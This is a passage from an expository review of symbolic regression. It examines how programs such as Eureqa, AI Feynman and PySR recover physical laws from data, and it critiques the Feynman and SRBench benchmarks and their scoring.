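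The charge of hidden physics is partly right, but it goes too far for conserved quantities. Hillar and Sommer suggest that the program actually compared each position with its own velocity, using plain derivatives. They note that the energy passes this test because of Hamilton's equations, and that with the opposite sign the test becomes Newton's second law. But in the oscillator, the condition with the minus sign only means that f does not change with time, which is what "conserved" means in any subject. Their reconstruction also does not explain the double pendulum. Its arms exchange energy through the term ω₁ω₂cos(θ₁ − θ₂), so even the true energy fails the test when the test is applied to one arm alone.

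The criticism does hold for Lagrangians. A Lagrangian is not constant, so the only reason to search with the reversed sign is that we already know from mechanics that the search could find something useful. Hillar and Sommer show that the reversal works only if the kinetic energy is a plain sum of squared velocities. This excludes the double pendulum, although Schmidt and Lipson claim in their text to find both kinds of energy law for every device. Hills, Grütter and Hudson (2015), in *An algorithm for discovering Lagrangians automatically from data*, agree that the claim is false except in trivial cases, and note that Schmidt and Lipson did not repeat it in 2010.

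*Science* rejected the comment. A bibliography of genetic programming lists an earlier version, Hillar and Sommer's *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (2009), and refers to a rebuttal by Schmidt from the same year. The 2010 chapter gives the score only for two variables and leaves out the disputed correction.

Hills and colleagues, by contrast, openly built a physical principle into their score. Under the principle of least action, a system's actual path makes a certain total, calculated from the Lagrangian, stationary compared with nearby paths. Their program recovered the Lagrangian of a simulated non-linear oscillator in under five seconds, with coefficients correct to six decimal places. It too had to avoid trivial answers, because some expressions satisfy the principle on every path. Hills and colleagues therefore also scored each candidate on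 an invented path that the system could not follow, and penalised those that did well there. Kuang, Wang and colleagues' *Advancing Symbolic Discovery on Unsupervised Data* (2025) continues the search for better safeguards.

### Choosing the variables, the data and the vocabulary

Schmidt and Lipson acknowledged that the law their program found depended on the variables they supplied. When they gave it only the pendulum's position coordinates, it returned the equation of a circle, because the bob moves along one. It returned energy laws when they supplied angles and angular velocities, and the equation of motion when they added accelerations. For the double pendulum, they withheld accelerations because they wanted only energy laws. As with BACON, people had prepared the input data. To calculate the angles, the researchers projected the three-dimensional marker positions recorded by the cameras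 onto the plane of the swing and used an arctangent.

The result also depended on which recordings the program was given. With only fast, chaotic swings, it found conservation of angular momentum, which is nearly true when gravity has little influence. With only slow swings in which the arms moved together, it found approximations that hold only for small angles. It found the exact energy law only when given a mixture of the two, and recognising the other results as approximations required knowing the right answer.

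The vocabulary already contained sine and cosine, the functions that a pendulum's energy requires. Without them the program returned

ω² + 9.7108θ² − 0.7042θ⁴

The Taylor series of the exact law, ignoring its constant term, begins ω² + 9.8θ² − 0.817θ⁴. The fitted coefficients differ slightly, probably because they compensate for the missing higher-order terms. The approximation is impressive, but gravity's role is harder to see in it than in the cosine form.

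Schmidt and Lipson cut the double-pendulum search from between 30 and 40 hours to 7 or 8 by starting it with terms from laws the program had already found for the simpler devices. However, people decided which systems were related and how their velocities corresponded.

The genetic program recovered the energy law from noisy measurements and could not have recalled it, since it has no memory of textbooks. However, people had already narrowed its search space considerably. The phrase "without any prior knowledge" is therefore true of the starting formulas in the basic runs, but not of the experiment as a whole.

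### Eureqa

Schmidt and Lipson released their software, named Eureqa, as a free download in November 2009. According to Quanta Magazine's *Powerful 'Machine Scientists' Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data*, they wanted it to reduce tables with many columns to an equation in the few variables that matter. "You throw at it everything and the kitchen sink," Lipson said. The pendulum experiments had not tested whether it could pick out the relevant variables, because every variable in them was relevant.

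In an early trial described in Science News' *Software Scientist*, John Wikswo of Vanderbilt University and Jerry Jenkins of the HudsonAlpha Institute for Biotechnology gave Lipson seven equations that describe how yeast processes glucose, without telling the Cornell team what the equations represented. The team generated data from the equations, added random errors and used Eureqa to recover them. Not knowing the subject, the team could not use biology to guide the search, but the data came from the target equations and so still contained the right variables.

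Schmidt later founded Nutonian to sell the program, Eureqa, and the software firm DataRobot bought the company in 2017. *SynPAT* (2025) lists Eureqa as one of at least two commercial systems for symbolic regression and traces its algorithm to the 2009 paper. Eureqa also became a standard baseline for newer methods, notably on a set of equations from physics textbooks.

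## The Feynman equations as a test set

BACON and Eureqa became known for examples that their developers had chosen, and neither had a success rate over a fixed list of laws. In *AI Feynman* (2019), Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, provided such a list by turning 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures into tables of numbers. They published the tables with a program, also called AI Feynman, that recovered all 100 equations.

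The equations were chosen from Feynman's lectures, with preference for the most complex, and none contain derivatives or integrals. The set still ranges from F = qE, the force on a charge in an electric field, to Newton's law of gravitation with nine input variables. Each equation has a table of 100,000 rows, with inputs drawn at random, usually uniformly between 1 and 5, and the output calculated without noise. A second table gives the physical units of every quantity. A program counts as solving an equation if algebra software can reduce the difference between its formula and the true one to zero.

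Udrescu and Tegmark added 20 harder equations from four advanced textbooks, picking ones that were "both famous and complicated". These equations include the Compton and Rutherford scattering formulas and the equation of an elliptical orbit.

Earlier test sets were small and used mostly invented functions. A typical set has ten, such as x⁶ + x⁵ + x⁴ + x³ + x² + x. The Feynman set was free to download, had known answers and resembled physics. Makke and Chawla describe it as the largest database for symbolic regression. SRBench then adopted it, which confirmed it as the standard.

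### From nine variables to a polynomial

AI Feynman relies on six properties that formulas in physics often have. Their units balance, parts of them are low-order polynomials, they combine a few simple functions, and they are smooth. Many also have symmetries, or separate into parts with no variables in common. Each step of the program exploits one or more of these properties. Newton's law for two masses at points in space shows how:

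F = Gm₁m₂ / ((x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)² + (z₂ − z₁)²)

The program receives columns for F, G, the two masses and the six coordinates, with their units.

It begins with dimensional analysis. The two sides of a physical equation must have the same units, so the program looks for a product of powers of the inputs that has the units of force. This only requires solving a few linear equations for the exponents, and one answer is Gm₁²/x₁². The program divides F by this product and replaces the nine inputs with six ratios that have no units: a = m₂/m₁, b = x₂/x₁, c = y₂/x₁, d = y₁/x₁, e = z₂/x₁ and f = z₁/x₁. The unknown function is now

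a / ((b − 1)² + (c − d)² + (e − f)²)

although the program has only its values.

The program next tries to find the formula directly in two ways. It first fits polynomials up to degree four, which fails here because the function is a ratio. It then tries every string of symbols in order of length, using variables, arithmetic, a few constants and functions such as sine and square root. This brute-force search could in principle solve any equation in the set, but the formula above is 23 symbols long. Udrescu and Tegmark estimate that the search would have taken about two years to find a 16-symbol formula elsewhere in their tests.

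The program therefore trains a neural network to predict the output from the inputs. It needs the network because it wants to know the function's value at points that are not in the table. To test whether only the difference between c and d matters, it adds 1 to both and checks whether the network's prediction stays the same. The change must be less than seven times the network's own typical error. The test succeeds for c and d and again for e and f, so the program replaces the four variables with g = c − d and h = e − f. (The x coordinates need no such step, because dividing by x₁ has already merged them into b.)

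The network also reveals whether the function is a product of separate parts. For a function of two variables the test is

f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, c₂) × f(c₁, x₂) / f(c₁, c₂)

where c₁ and c₂ are fixed values, in practice the averages of the two columns. This holds everywhere only if the function is something in x₁ times something in x₂. In the gravitation problem, a separates from b, g and h. The program writes a new table for each part and starts again from the beginning on both. The first part is simply a, which the polynomial step finds at once. The second is a ratio, but the program also tries simple transformations of the output, such as its square, logarithm or inverse. The inverse is

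b² − 2b + 1 + g² + h²

This is a polynomial of degree two. The program then multiplies the parts together and undoes the substitutions.

The run took about 100 minutes. According to the paper's results table, gravitation needed a million rows of data, more than any other equation, while most needed ten. The network has to learn the function very accurately before its tests can be trusted, whereas a polynomial fit or a brute-force search can often identify a short formula from a handful of exact points.

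### All 100, against 71 for Eureqa

AI Feynman was a large advance in 2019. Udrescu and Tegmark allowed two hours of processor time per equation, and AI Feynman solved all 100 while Eureqa solved 71. (The paper's conclusion gives 68, but its tables add up to 71.) Of the 20 harder equations, AI Feynman solved 90% and Eureqa solved 15%.

The perfect score overstates what the program could do on unfamiliar equations, because Udrescu and Tegmark had tuned it on the same 100. They acknowledge this and call these equations a training set. They selected the other 20 only after fixing the program's settings, so 18 out of 20 is better evidence, although the sample is small.

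The AI Feynman paper attributes the largest gains to the neural network, but its record of which step solved which equation only partly supports this. Of the 29 equations that Eureqa missed, AI Feynman used the network's tests on about seven. It solved the rest with dimensional analysis, polynomial fitting and brute-force search. Another 26 of the 100 equations, all of which Eureqa also solved, needed only dimensional analysis, which left just a number to find.

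The program relies more on the network when it has no units. Udrescu and Tegmark reran the 100 equations without dimensional analysis, and the program still solved 93, often by using the network to remove variables one at a time. For gravitation it used the network six times. The result without dimensional analysis is probably the fairer one to compare with Eureqa's, since nothing in their description of the Eureqa runs suggests that Eureqa had the units.

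Notation was partly responsible for both failures on the harder set. One formula, for an electric charge near a conducting sphere, contained a factor of 4π, which takes seven symbols in the program's vocabulary. Finding the formula by brute force would have taken about 100 times the age of the universe. Udrescu and Tegmark note that the program could have found it quickly with Coulomb's constant in place of 1/4πε and a symbol for squaring. The other formula, for the power radiated as gravitational waves, separates into two parts, but one part varied over such a wide range that the network was too inaccurate to detect the separation.

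In *AI Feynman 2.0*, Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020) made the program more tolerant of noise, typically by orders of magnitude, and extended its tests to more general ways of splitting a formula.

### Do textbook formulas suit the program?

The six assumptions fit the Feynman equations well but should fit other equations less well. Udrescu and Tegmark also tested their program on a set of mostly arbitrary combinations of functions, where it solved 66.7% and Eureqa solved 48.9%. Both scores were roughly a third lower than on the Feynman equations, most likely because the arbitrary functions were harder for both programs. Udrescu and Tegmark attribute their program's lower score to a lack of symmetry and separability for its network to exploit, but that would not explain Eureqa's drop, since Eureqa looks for neither.

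*Statistical Patterns in the Equations of Physics* (2024) gives better evidence that physics formulas have a distinctive style. It counts the operators in three collections of formulas, one of them from the Feynman lectures. In the lectures, multiplication has a frequency of 22%, division 12%, and cosine less than 1%. The other two collections have very similar distributions, so a search that tries products first will do well on all three.

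*ParFam* (Scholl, Hauger and colleagues, 2023) uses another regularity: physical laws rarely put one function inside another, as in sin(cos x). It leaves such formulas out of its search. For four variables and three functions, the paper estimates that this keeps about 82% of all possible formulas with ten operations, roughly the length of a typical Feynman equation. The restriction makes the search much easier, and the method was among the best on the Feynman set.

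These assumptions are legitimate for a program that looks for physical laws, and human physicists make them too. But textbooks contain laws that people have already found and that fit on one line. A method tuned to those laws may do worse on laws that remain undiscovered, perhaps because they lack the same convenient properties.

### A different speed of light in every row

Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery*, accept the choice of equations but object to the data generated from them. Almost every input lies between 1 and 5, whether it stands for the mass of a planet or the permittivity of the vacuum, which is about 8.85 × 10⁻¹² F/m. Physical constants vary too, so the speed of light and the gravitational constant differ from row to row. Variables that should be whole numbers take fractional values, and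 positions are never negative.

Treating constants as variables also helped AI Feynman. When G has its own column, the units of Newton's law balance. If G is a fixed number hidden in the data, no product of masses and distances has the units of force, because none of them involves time. Dimensional analysis then fails unless the user supplies G, which requires already knowing something important about the law.

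Some of the Feynman problems become identical when their variables are stripped of physical meaning. Friction is F = μN, the coefficient of friction times the normal force, and the force on a charge is F = qE. *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression* (2025) lists the Feynman formulas with neutral variable names, so both of these appear as x₀x₁. Their sampling ranges are also the same, so any method that ignores units gets the same problem twice. Matsubara and colleagues found that about a quarter of the problems have one to five such duplicates.

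Every input column in the Feynman tables belongs in the answer, so the tables never test whether a method can recognize irrelevant variables. Somebody who measured friction without knowing the law might well record the contact area and the object's speed too, and would have to discover that neither matters.

### 240 new tables

Matsubara and colleagues rebuilt all 120 datasets. They fixed the constants at their real values, restored integer values and signs where variables call for them, and chose ranges, in standard units, that suit an experiment that could demonstrate each law. Most variables now span two powers of ten, with small and large values equally represented. In the original gravitation dataset, G and the masses varied between 1 and 2. In the new version, G is fixed at 6.674 × 10⁻¹¹, the masses run from 1 to 1,000 kilograms and the coordinates from 1 to 10 metres. They sorted the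 problems into 30 easy, 40 medium and 50 hard, based on the number of operations in the formula and the width of the ranges.

They then made a second copy of each dataset with one to three dummy variables, which are columns of random numbers unrelated to the output. These are cruder than real irrelevant measurements, which are often correlated with other variables. The contact area of a block, for example, might be correlated with its weight. The typical size of a dummy variable can also be anything from 10⁻³² to 10³².

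The new ranges are more realistic overall, but they have their own faults. For the speed of sound, the listed atmospheric pressures are between 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, while the real value is about 10⁵ pascals. Somebody probably got the sign of an exponent wrong, and the resulting speed of sound is a few millimetres per second.

The dataset for relativistic momentum has a more interesting problem. The law is

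p = m₀v / √(1 − v²/c²)

and differs from the classical p = m₀v only by the square root. In the original data, v was between 1 and 2 and c between 3 and 10, so the root could change the answer by as much as 34%. In the rebuilt data, v stays below 10⁷ metres per second, a thirtieth of the speed of light, and the root never changes the answer by more than 0.06%. Matsubara and colleagues cite this equation as one whose old ranges made relativistic and classical laws hard to tell apart, yet their own ranges make it harder. The classical formula would easily pass a test of R² above 0.999. Realistic data often have this drawback, since most everyday measurements of momentum say nothing about relativity.

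### Counting edits

Symbolic recovery gives no credit for a near miss. Matsubara and colleagues therefore propose a normalised edit distance between expression trees. The edit distance d is the smallest number of steps that turn one tree into the other, where a step inserts, deletes or renames a node. Dividing by the number of nodes in the true tree, and capping the result at 1, gives

distance = min(1, d / number of nodes in the true tree)

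Before the comparison, algebra software simplifies both formulas and replaces their numerical coefficients with a general symbol, so the coefficients' values don't affect the result.

Take the torque τ = rF sin θ, which a force F exerts at distance r and angle θ. In the software's trees, one multiplication node can hold several factors, so this tree has five nodes: the multiplication, r, F, the sine and θ. Five possible answers would score as follows, with SRBench's recovery rule, which allows an added or multiplied constant, for comparison:

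| Answer | Edits | Distance | Recovered under SRBench's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| rF sin θ | none | 0 | yes |
| rF cos θ | rename the sine | 1/5 = 0.2 | no |
| rFθ | delete the sine | 1/5 = 0.2 | no |
| rF | delete the sine and θ | 2/5 = 0.4 | no |
| rF sin θ + 0.01 | insert a plus and a constant | 2/5 = 0.4 | yes |

The distance ranks the cosine formula, which predicts the largest torque where the true torque is zero, above a formula that is correct except for a small offset. It also gives the cosine formula and rFθ the same score, although rFθ is an excellent approximation at small angles. The distance measures how similar the written formulas are, so people would need to look at fit as well.

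To test whether edit distance agrees with human judgement, Matsubara and colleagues asked 23 volunteers, all with doctorates or studying for one, to rate how close the programs' formulas were to the true equations on 24 problems. The ratings had a correlation of −0.416 with edit distance (negative because a smaller distance means a closer match) and almost none with R². Edit distance therefore predicts perceived similarity better than R² does, but it accounts for only about 17% of the variation in the ratings. R² was never meant to measure resemblance to a known equation, which is what the volunteers were rating.

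### How far the scores fell

Matsubara and colleagues ran several newer methods and five that SRBench had already tested on the original equations. The table gives the percentage of equations recovered. The last column combines their separate results for the easy, medium and hard sets.

| Method | Original data | Rebuilt data | Rebuilt data with dummy variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Feynman | 53.0 | 9.2 | 0 |
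| AFP-FE | 26.1 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| AFP | 20.4 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| DSR | 19.1 | 15.8 | 3.3 |
| gplearn | 15.7 | 1.7 | 0 |
| uDSR | not compared | 20.0 | 5.0 |
| PySR | not compared | 26.7 | 6.7 |

AFP, AFP-FE and gplearn use genetic programming, and AFP-FE is based on Schmidt and Lipson's work. DSR trains a neural network by trial and error to propose formulas, and uDSR combines DSR with several other methods, including AI Feynman.

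AI Feynman lost the most, which fits the view that its success depended on how its makers had prepared the data. But the new tables are also a tenth as long, and its network needs many rows. The size of the numbers explains another part of the general decline. *KAN-SR* (2025) notes that variables spanning many orders of magnitude make the search much harder. A formula for the precession of a magnetic moment now has a coefficient of about 10³⁴ instead of 4π. A physicist would choose convenient units before starting, so a program's failure without this step shows a practical weakness more than an inability to find the form of a law. DSR's small decline was not statistically significant.

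Dummy variables did further damage, and they exposed a weakness in scoring by fit. On the easy problems, the share of DSR's formulas with R² above 0.999 rose from 63.3% to 76.7% when the dummies were added, while its recovery rate fell from 46.7% to 10%. About 45% of its accurate formulas contained at least one dummy variable. For friction, it had found x₀x₁ in the clean data. With a dummy x₂ in the table it returned

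x₀x₁ × exp(−x₂²/(x₁ + x₂)) × cos(x₀x₂)

Here x₂ was most likely tiny, which would make both extra factors almost exactly 1. The formula would then predict as well as the true law, but anyone who read it would conclude that friction depends on an unrelated quantity. PySR, which penalises complexity more strictly, still returned x₀x₁. None of its formulas that contained a dummy variable reached an R² of 0.999.

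Edit distance is useful on these datasets because many methods have recovery rates of zero, which cannot separate them. But the scores depend heavily on how researchers run each program. Matsubara and colleagues report distances for PySR of 0.269, 0.537 and 0.785 on the easy, medium and hard sets without dummy variables. *GESR* (2026) reports 0.448, 0.691 and 0.744 for PySR on sets of the same name, and 0.496, 0.545 and 0.602 for its own method. On the medium set, GESR therefore beats PySR in its own comparison but is slightly worse than PySR in the earlier one. *MOSAIC-SR* (2026) copies the older methods' scores from Matsubara and colleagues instead of rerunning the methods, so the baselines stay fixed but the methods did not all run under the same conditions.

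Researchers still use the original tables as well. In *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment* (2026), a pre-trained network named Flash-ANSR leads on the noise-free Feynman equations, with an R² above 0.999 in 89.5% of runs, ahead of the genetic program Operon at 85.2%. On a set of equations from the study of dynamical systems, its score fell to 41.4% with 10% noise, while the paper's own method scored 65.0%. Flash-ANSR was trained on inputs drawn independently and evenly, much like those Udrescu and Tegmark generated for the Feynman equations, and this similarity may account for some of its lead there. Language models may have a different advantage, since the equations themselves may be in their training data.

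## SRBench: comparing methods on shared problems

The Feynman equations gave researchers a shared list of targets, but each group still chose its own rivals, settings and time limits. In earlier years groups usually chose their own formulas too, and most of these were tiny. John Koza, who popularised genetic programming in the early 1990s, used this one:

x⁴ + x³ + x² + x

Kahlmeyer and colleagues count twelve formulas in the Nguyen set, another popular benchmark. Several are polynomials of the same kind, and one is sin(x²)cos(x) − 1, which sparse regression could not produce in Makke and Chawla's test.

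Koza's quartic is easy partly because it has no constants to fit. A program can write it as

x + x(x + x(x + x × x))

with six operators and seven copies of x. For the four arithmetical operators and the single tip x, Lample and Charton's formula gives 132 × 4⁶ = 540,672 trees of that size. A computer can try them all quickly, so success on the quartic is weak evidence for any method.

*Where are we now?* (Orzechowski, La Cava and Moore, 2018) cites a survey of conference papers from 2009 to 2011 in which the average paper used 2.4 test problems. About 26% of the papers used the quartic polynomial, which other researchers have since blacklisted as too trivial. Orzechowski and colleagues compared four genetic programs with established machine-learning methods on 94 real-world datasets. A genetic program named EPLEX predicted new data best, slightly ahead of XGBoost, a standard method that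 combines many decision trees. However, EPLEX needed a million evaluations to do this, ten times as many as the other genetic programs were allowed. The comparison measured only fit, so it did not show whether any of the programs could recover a law.

### The 2021 comparison

SRBench, the same group's larger successor, tested both abilities. *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2021) compared 14 symbolic regression methods and seven other machine-learning methods on 252 problems. Of these, 130 have a known target equation, according to *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025), which reuses them. These are 116 Feynman equations and 14 equations from simulated dynamical systems, such as populations of predators and prey, where the task is to find a formula for a rate of change. The other 122 are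 "black-box" problems, which are data tables without a target equation. SRBench scores methods on these only by how well they predict withheld rows and how short their formulas are.

Ten of the 14 methods evolve a population of formulas. The other four are AI Feynman 2, DSR, which uses a neural network, a Bayesian sampler, and a sparse regression method. Each method ran ten times on each dataset.

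Under SRBench's recovery rule, a formula may differ from the true one by an added constant or a constant factor, but not both, so 2qE + 3 fails as an answer for the electric force F = qE. A formula that is only a constant also fails. La Cava and colleagues reported a looser standard too, which required only an R² above 0.999.

To test robustness, they added random errors to the outputs of the problems with known targets:

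y′ = y + ε, where ε has mean 0 and standard deviation γ√(Σyᵢ²/N)

The noise level γ was 0, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. In the Feynman table for F = qE, both inputs lie between 1 and 5, so the force ranges from 1 to 25, and its root mean square is about 10.3. At the highest noise level, the typical error is a tenth of that, or about 1, which is as large as the weakest forces in the table. Even the true law then has an R² of only about 0.96 on the noisy rows. A program can raise that score by adding terms that fit the noise, but this moves its equation away from the true law.

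### Good fit and good recovery came from different programs

The genetic program Operon achieved the best fit on the black-box problems. *SRBench++* (de França, Virgolin and colleagues, 2024) describes the overall result as a success for recent genetic programs on real-world tables. Many of the leading programs combined evolution with a separate routine for fitting constants.

AI Feynman had the highest recovery rate when the data had no noise, but its 53% on the Feynman equations is well below the perfect score that Udrescu and Tegmark reported for the first version. The shared tables don't include physical units, so methods can't use dimensional analysis, and every method had a fixed budget. These two differences probably explain much of the gap.

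La Cava and colleagues found that AI Feynman lost its lead when the data were noisy, and several approaches recovered equations about equally well. This fits how AI Feynman works, since noise interferes with both its neural network's symmetry tests and its search for short formulas that match the data almost exactly. Genetic programs depend less on exact matches, but noise affects them too. When Kahlmeyer and colleagues ran PySR, a genetic program, on the Feynman equations, its recovery rate fell steadily as they added noise. The length of the target equation mattered even more. PySR found nearly all equations with one to three operators and almost none with more than 13.

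Kahlmeyer and colleagues also built a set of 1,000 secret formulas, because SRBench's answers are public and developers can tune their programs to them. PySR recovered 29% of the secret formulas, gplearn recovered 5%, and Operon and DSR recovered none. The test used each program's default settings, so careful tuning might have raised these scores. Operon also did badly on partial matches, measured as the share of sub-expressions that each answer had in common with its target. It averaged 0.13, against 0.25 for ordinary linear regression, which got no formula right but gave short answers with few wrong parts. A program can evidently be among the best at fitting tables and still return formulas that bear little resemblance to the equations behind them.

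### One formula in half the black-box tables

About half of the black-box problems were variants of a single synthetic family, which takes its name from the statistician Jerome Friedman. The outputs in these tables come from the formula

y = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ + noise

The variants differ in the number of rows, the correlation between inputs and the number of irrelevant columns. So half of the score for "real-world" fit depended on how well a method approximated one artificial formula. Because that formula is known, these tables were not true black boxes and could have been used to test recovery.

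Other critics objected to the aggregate rankings. A method's median over 122 problems hides which problems it handles well, and in SRBench it also gave the Friedman family a lot of weight. Formula length was hard to compare too. *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* points out that SRBench let each program supply its own measure of complexity. The paper instead counts the nodes in the simplified formulas.

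De França and colleagues responded with a smaller comparison on artificial datasets, each built to test one ability, such as ignoring irrelevant inputs, coping with noise or predicting outside the training range. Testing each ability separately makes it easier to see why a program fails, although artificial data can't show how often each difficulty occurs in practice. Experts also judged how interpretable the formulas were.

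### The 2025 revision

In *Call for Action*, Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) rebuilt SRBench with more methods and far fewer problems. They tested 25 methods on 24 datasets, running each method 30 times on each dataset. Each run had one processor core, up to six hours to choose settings and one hour for the final search.

Half of the 24 datasets are black-box problems from the old collection. Aldeia and colleagues first removed the problems on which every earlier method, or plain linear regression, had reached an R² of 0.99. They then grouped the rest by size and by the earlier methods' results, and took one dataset from each of 12 groups. Three of these are Friedman problems, the maximum they allowed. The other 12 are small datasets from physics and astronomy, some with historical measurements and some with simulated ones.

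SRBench's web page now recommends using these results instead of the 2021 tables to choose methods to compare with a new one. The page describes the new roster as including all 14 original methods, but its list omits four of them. One of the four is AI Feynman, which had led on recovery, although the roster does include uDSR, which uses parts of AI Feynman.

Aldeia and colleagues drew performance profiles instead of a single ranking. Each method's curve shows how often it reaches or exceeds each possible threshold of R². The area under the curve ranges from 0, for a method that never gets above zero, to 1, for one that always fits perfectly. On the black-box problems, the genetic programs Brush, GP-GOMEA and GPZGD had some of the largest areas. (Aldeia had spent about three years of a doctorate working on Brush.) These overall curves use each method's best of 30 runs, as scored on the withheld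 rows. That is optimistic, because someone with a new problem has no withheld answers to use in picking the best run.

Aldeia's thesis ranks the same methods run by run, and the order changes. EQL, a small neural network with mathematical operators in place of its usual units, comes first on fit with an average rank of 7.5 out of 25. PS-Tree, which splits the data into regions and evolves a formula for each, follows with 8.5. But they come only 20th and 24th when ranked by shortness of formula. Rils-Rols, which repeatedly alters a formula and refits its constants, is the only method in the top ten on both counts, at seventh and ninth. The notion of an overall winner is weak, since even the top method on fit had an average rank of 7.5, no method was best on every dataset, and some that did poorly overall were best on one.

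The energy measurements are another reason for caution. Some of the fastest programs used more energy than slower ones because they used the processor and memory more heavily. Operon used the third-most energy, partly because it tunes its own settings during a run. The figures for pre-trained networks exclude the energy used to train them, which is usually far greater than the energy needed to run them.

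### When the data are real

On the 12 physics and astronomy datasets, Aldeia and colleagues compared the programs' answers with the accepted formulas. For almost every dataset, no program found a formula that was both shorter and more accurate than the accepted one. They list the answer that came closest to the accepted formula in its balance of size and accuracy. Four of these answers come from historical data:

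| Data | Rows | Accepted formula | Closest answer | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler: orbital period P, distance a | 6 | P = a^(3/2) | 1.98 tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Hubble: speed v, distance D | 32 | v = HD | D + 0.090 | 0.86 |
| Leavitt: brightness M, period P of a star | 26 | M = α log P + β | −0.94 log P | 0.97 |
| Titius–Bode: distance a, planet number n | 8 | a = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ | 0.34e^(1.51n) − 0.87 | 1.00 |

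The programs did not see the original numbers. Aldeia and colleagues had standardised every column, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This helps many programs to fit constants, but it makes simple laws longer. In astronomical units and years, Kepler's law needs three nodes. In standardised columns it has the form

P = c₁(a + c₂)^(3/2) + c₃

which needs nine. BACON's three rules, which found the law in three steps from the original columns, would be useless here.

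The answer for Kepler's data uses the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. The predicted period therefore can't exceed 2.76 standardised units, or about 37 years if the data were standardised using all six planets. Uranus, unknown to Kepler, takes 84 years to orbit the Sun. The perfect R² doesn't rule out this error, because the withheld quarter of the six rows contains only one or two planets.

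The small number of rows is only part of the explanation. Kahlmeyer and colleagues tested PySR on 40 Feynman equations with only five rows per input variable, and it still recovered 96.5% of them, though the data were noise-free and in a form that suited the formulas. Scoring probably mattered too, since it doesn't reward a program for choosing the power law over another formula with the same R² and about the same length.

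The only law that Aldeia and colleagues counted as recovered was Leavitt's, which relates the brightness of certain pulsating stars to their period. They credited the program ITEA with recovering it and gave the size of its formula, −0.94 log P, as three nodes. But the formula has four: a multiplication, a number, a logarithm and a variable. Counting the same way gives exactly their sizes for the other three formulas. Most likely the data already included the logarithm of the period, so ITEA only had to find a straight line. BACON's programmers had given similar help with Snell's law by supplying sines instead of angles.

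Hubble's data raise the opposite problem, because the answer, D + 0.090, arguably deserved credit it did not get. In 1929 Hubble reported that distant galaxies recede at speeds proportional to their distance, or v = HD. Once both columns have been standardised, this law generally becomes a straight line with an offset, which is the form of D + 0.090. Aldeia and colleagues describe the answer as a small edit away from the truth. Its low R² doesn't count against it either, because the measurements scatter widely and the accepted law doesn't fit them perfectly. A longer formula with a higher R² would probably have achieved it by fitting the scatter.

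The correct value of the constant is also unclear. Hubble's distances were badly wrong and gave a value of H around 500 kilometres per second per megaparsec, about seven times today's. A program that recovered today's value from Hubble's table would have either made a mistake or reproduced a value memorized from elsewhere.

### A rule that is not a law

The Titius–Bode rule is an eighteenth-century formula for the planets' distances from the Sun in astronomical units. It gives 0.4 for Mercury. For each planet after that, it adds to 0.4 a number that doubles each time, which is 0.3 for Venus, 0.6 for the Earth, 1.2 for Mars and so on.

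| Body | Rule | Actual distance | Error of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 | +3% |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 | −3% |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 | +5% |
| Ceres | 2.8 | 2.77 | +1% |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 | 0% |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.54 | +5% |
| Uranus | 19.6 | 19.19 | +2% |
| Neptune | 38.8 | 30.07 | +29% |

For the eight bodies from Mercury to Uranus, the rule has an R² of about 0.9987. The closest answer in the 2025 comparison has the same form, a constant plus an exponential. If the dataset's eight planet numbers are consecutive, the exponential part grows by a factor of about 1.9 at each step, close to the rule's doubling. According to Aldeia's thesis, the programs did better than the current hypothesis on this dataset, though experts would have to judge the result. But a formula with the same form and slightly different constants is the old rule refitted.

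The program succeeded by the usual standards because it found a short formula that fits the data and that people had already found. But it did not discover a law, since the rule has no accepted physical explanation and fails for Neptune. Kepler's third law follows from Newton's theory of gravity and, without any adjustment, correctly gives a period of 165 years from Neptune's distance.

An out-of-range test would not have shown at first that the rule was wrong. Uranus, discovered in 1781 after the rule was published, was within about 2% of the predicted distance. In 1801 astronomers found Ceres, the largest asteroid, at the rule's unfilled position between Mars and Jupiter. Only Neptune, discovered in 1846, clearly did not fit.

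The size of the rule's errors was an earlier warning. Its distance for Mars is off by 5%, and astronomers had known the actual distance far more precisely since Kepler's time. R² hides the problem because it compares a formula's errors with the spread of the data, and the planets' distances vary very widely. The errors are much too large to be chance, given the precision of the measurements. Aldeia and colleagues suggest that future comparisons take measurement uncertainty into account. Doing so here would have given grounds for doubting the rule even while every known planet seemed to obey it.

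## Newton's law of gravity from orbits: a recovery and a failure

Researchers can also use symbolic regression to examine a neural network that has learned to predict planetary motion. They run the network on many inputs, record its outputs and search for a formula that reproduces them. The formula describes the rule the network has learned, which may differ from the law that generated the data. Two research groups tried this with networks trained on orbits. One group recovered Newton's law of gravitation, while the other got a nonsensical formula.

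### Thirty years of planets and moons

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used the positions of 31 bodies, made up of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. The data came from NASA's Horizons service and cover 1980 to 2013 at half-hour intervals. The team used the first 30 years for training and the last three for validation.

The trajectories that the paper calls observed are partly calculated. NASA computes the orbits in Horizons from equations of motion that include gravity, and adjusts them to match observations. The positions between observations therefore come from Newton's law, with small corrections from relativity, and the data are much smoother than a telescope's record.

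The network was a graph network, which treats each body as a node and each of the 465 pairs of bodies as a link. Every body i has one adjustable number vᵢ. For each pair, a small neural network F takes the displacement d between the bodies and their two numbers, and returns a vector. The acceleration of body i is then

aᵢ = (1/vᵢ) Σⱼ F(dᵢⱼ, vᵢ, vⱼ)

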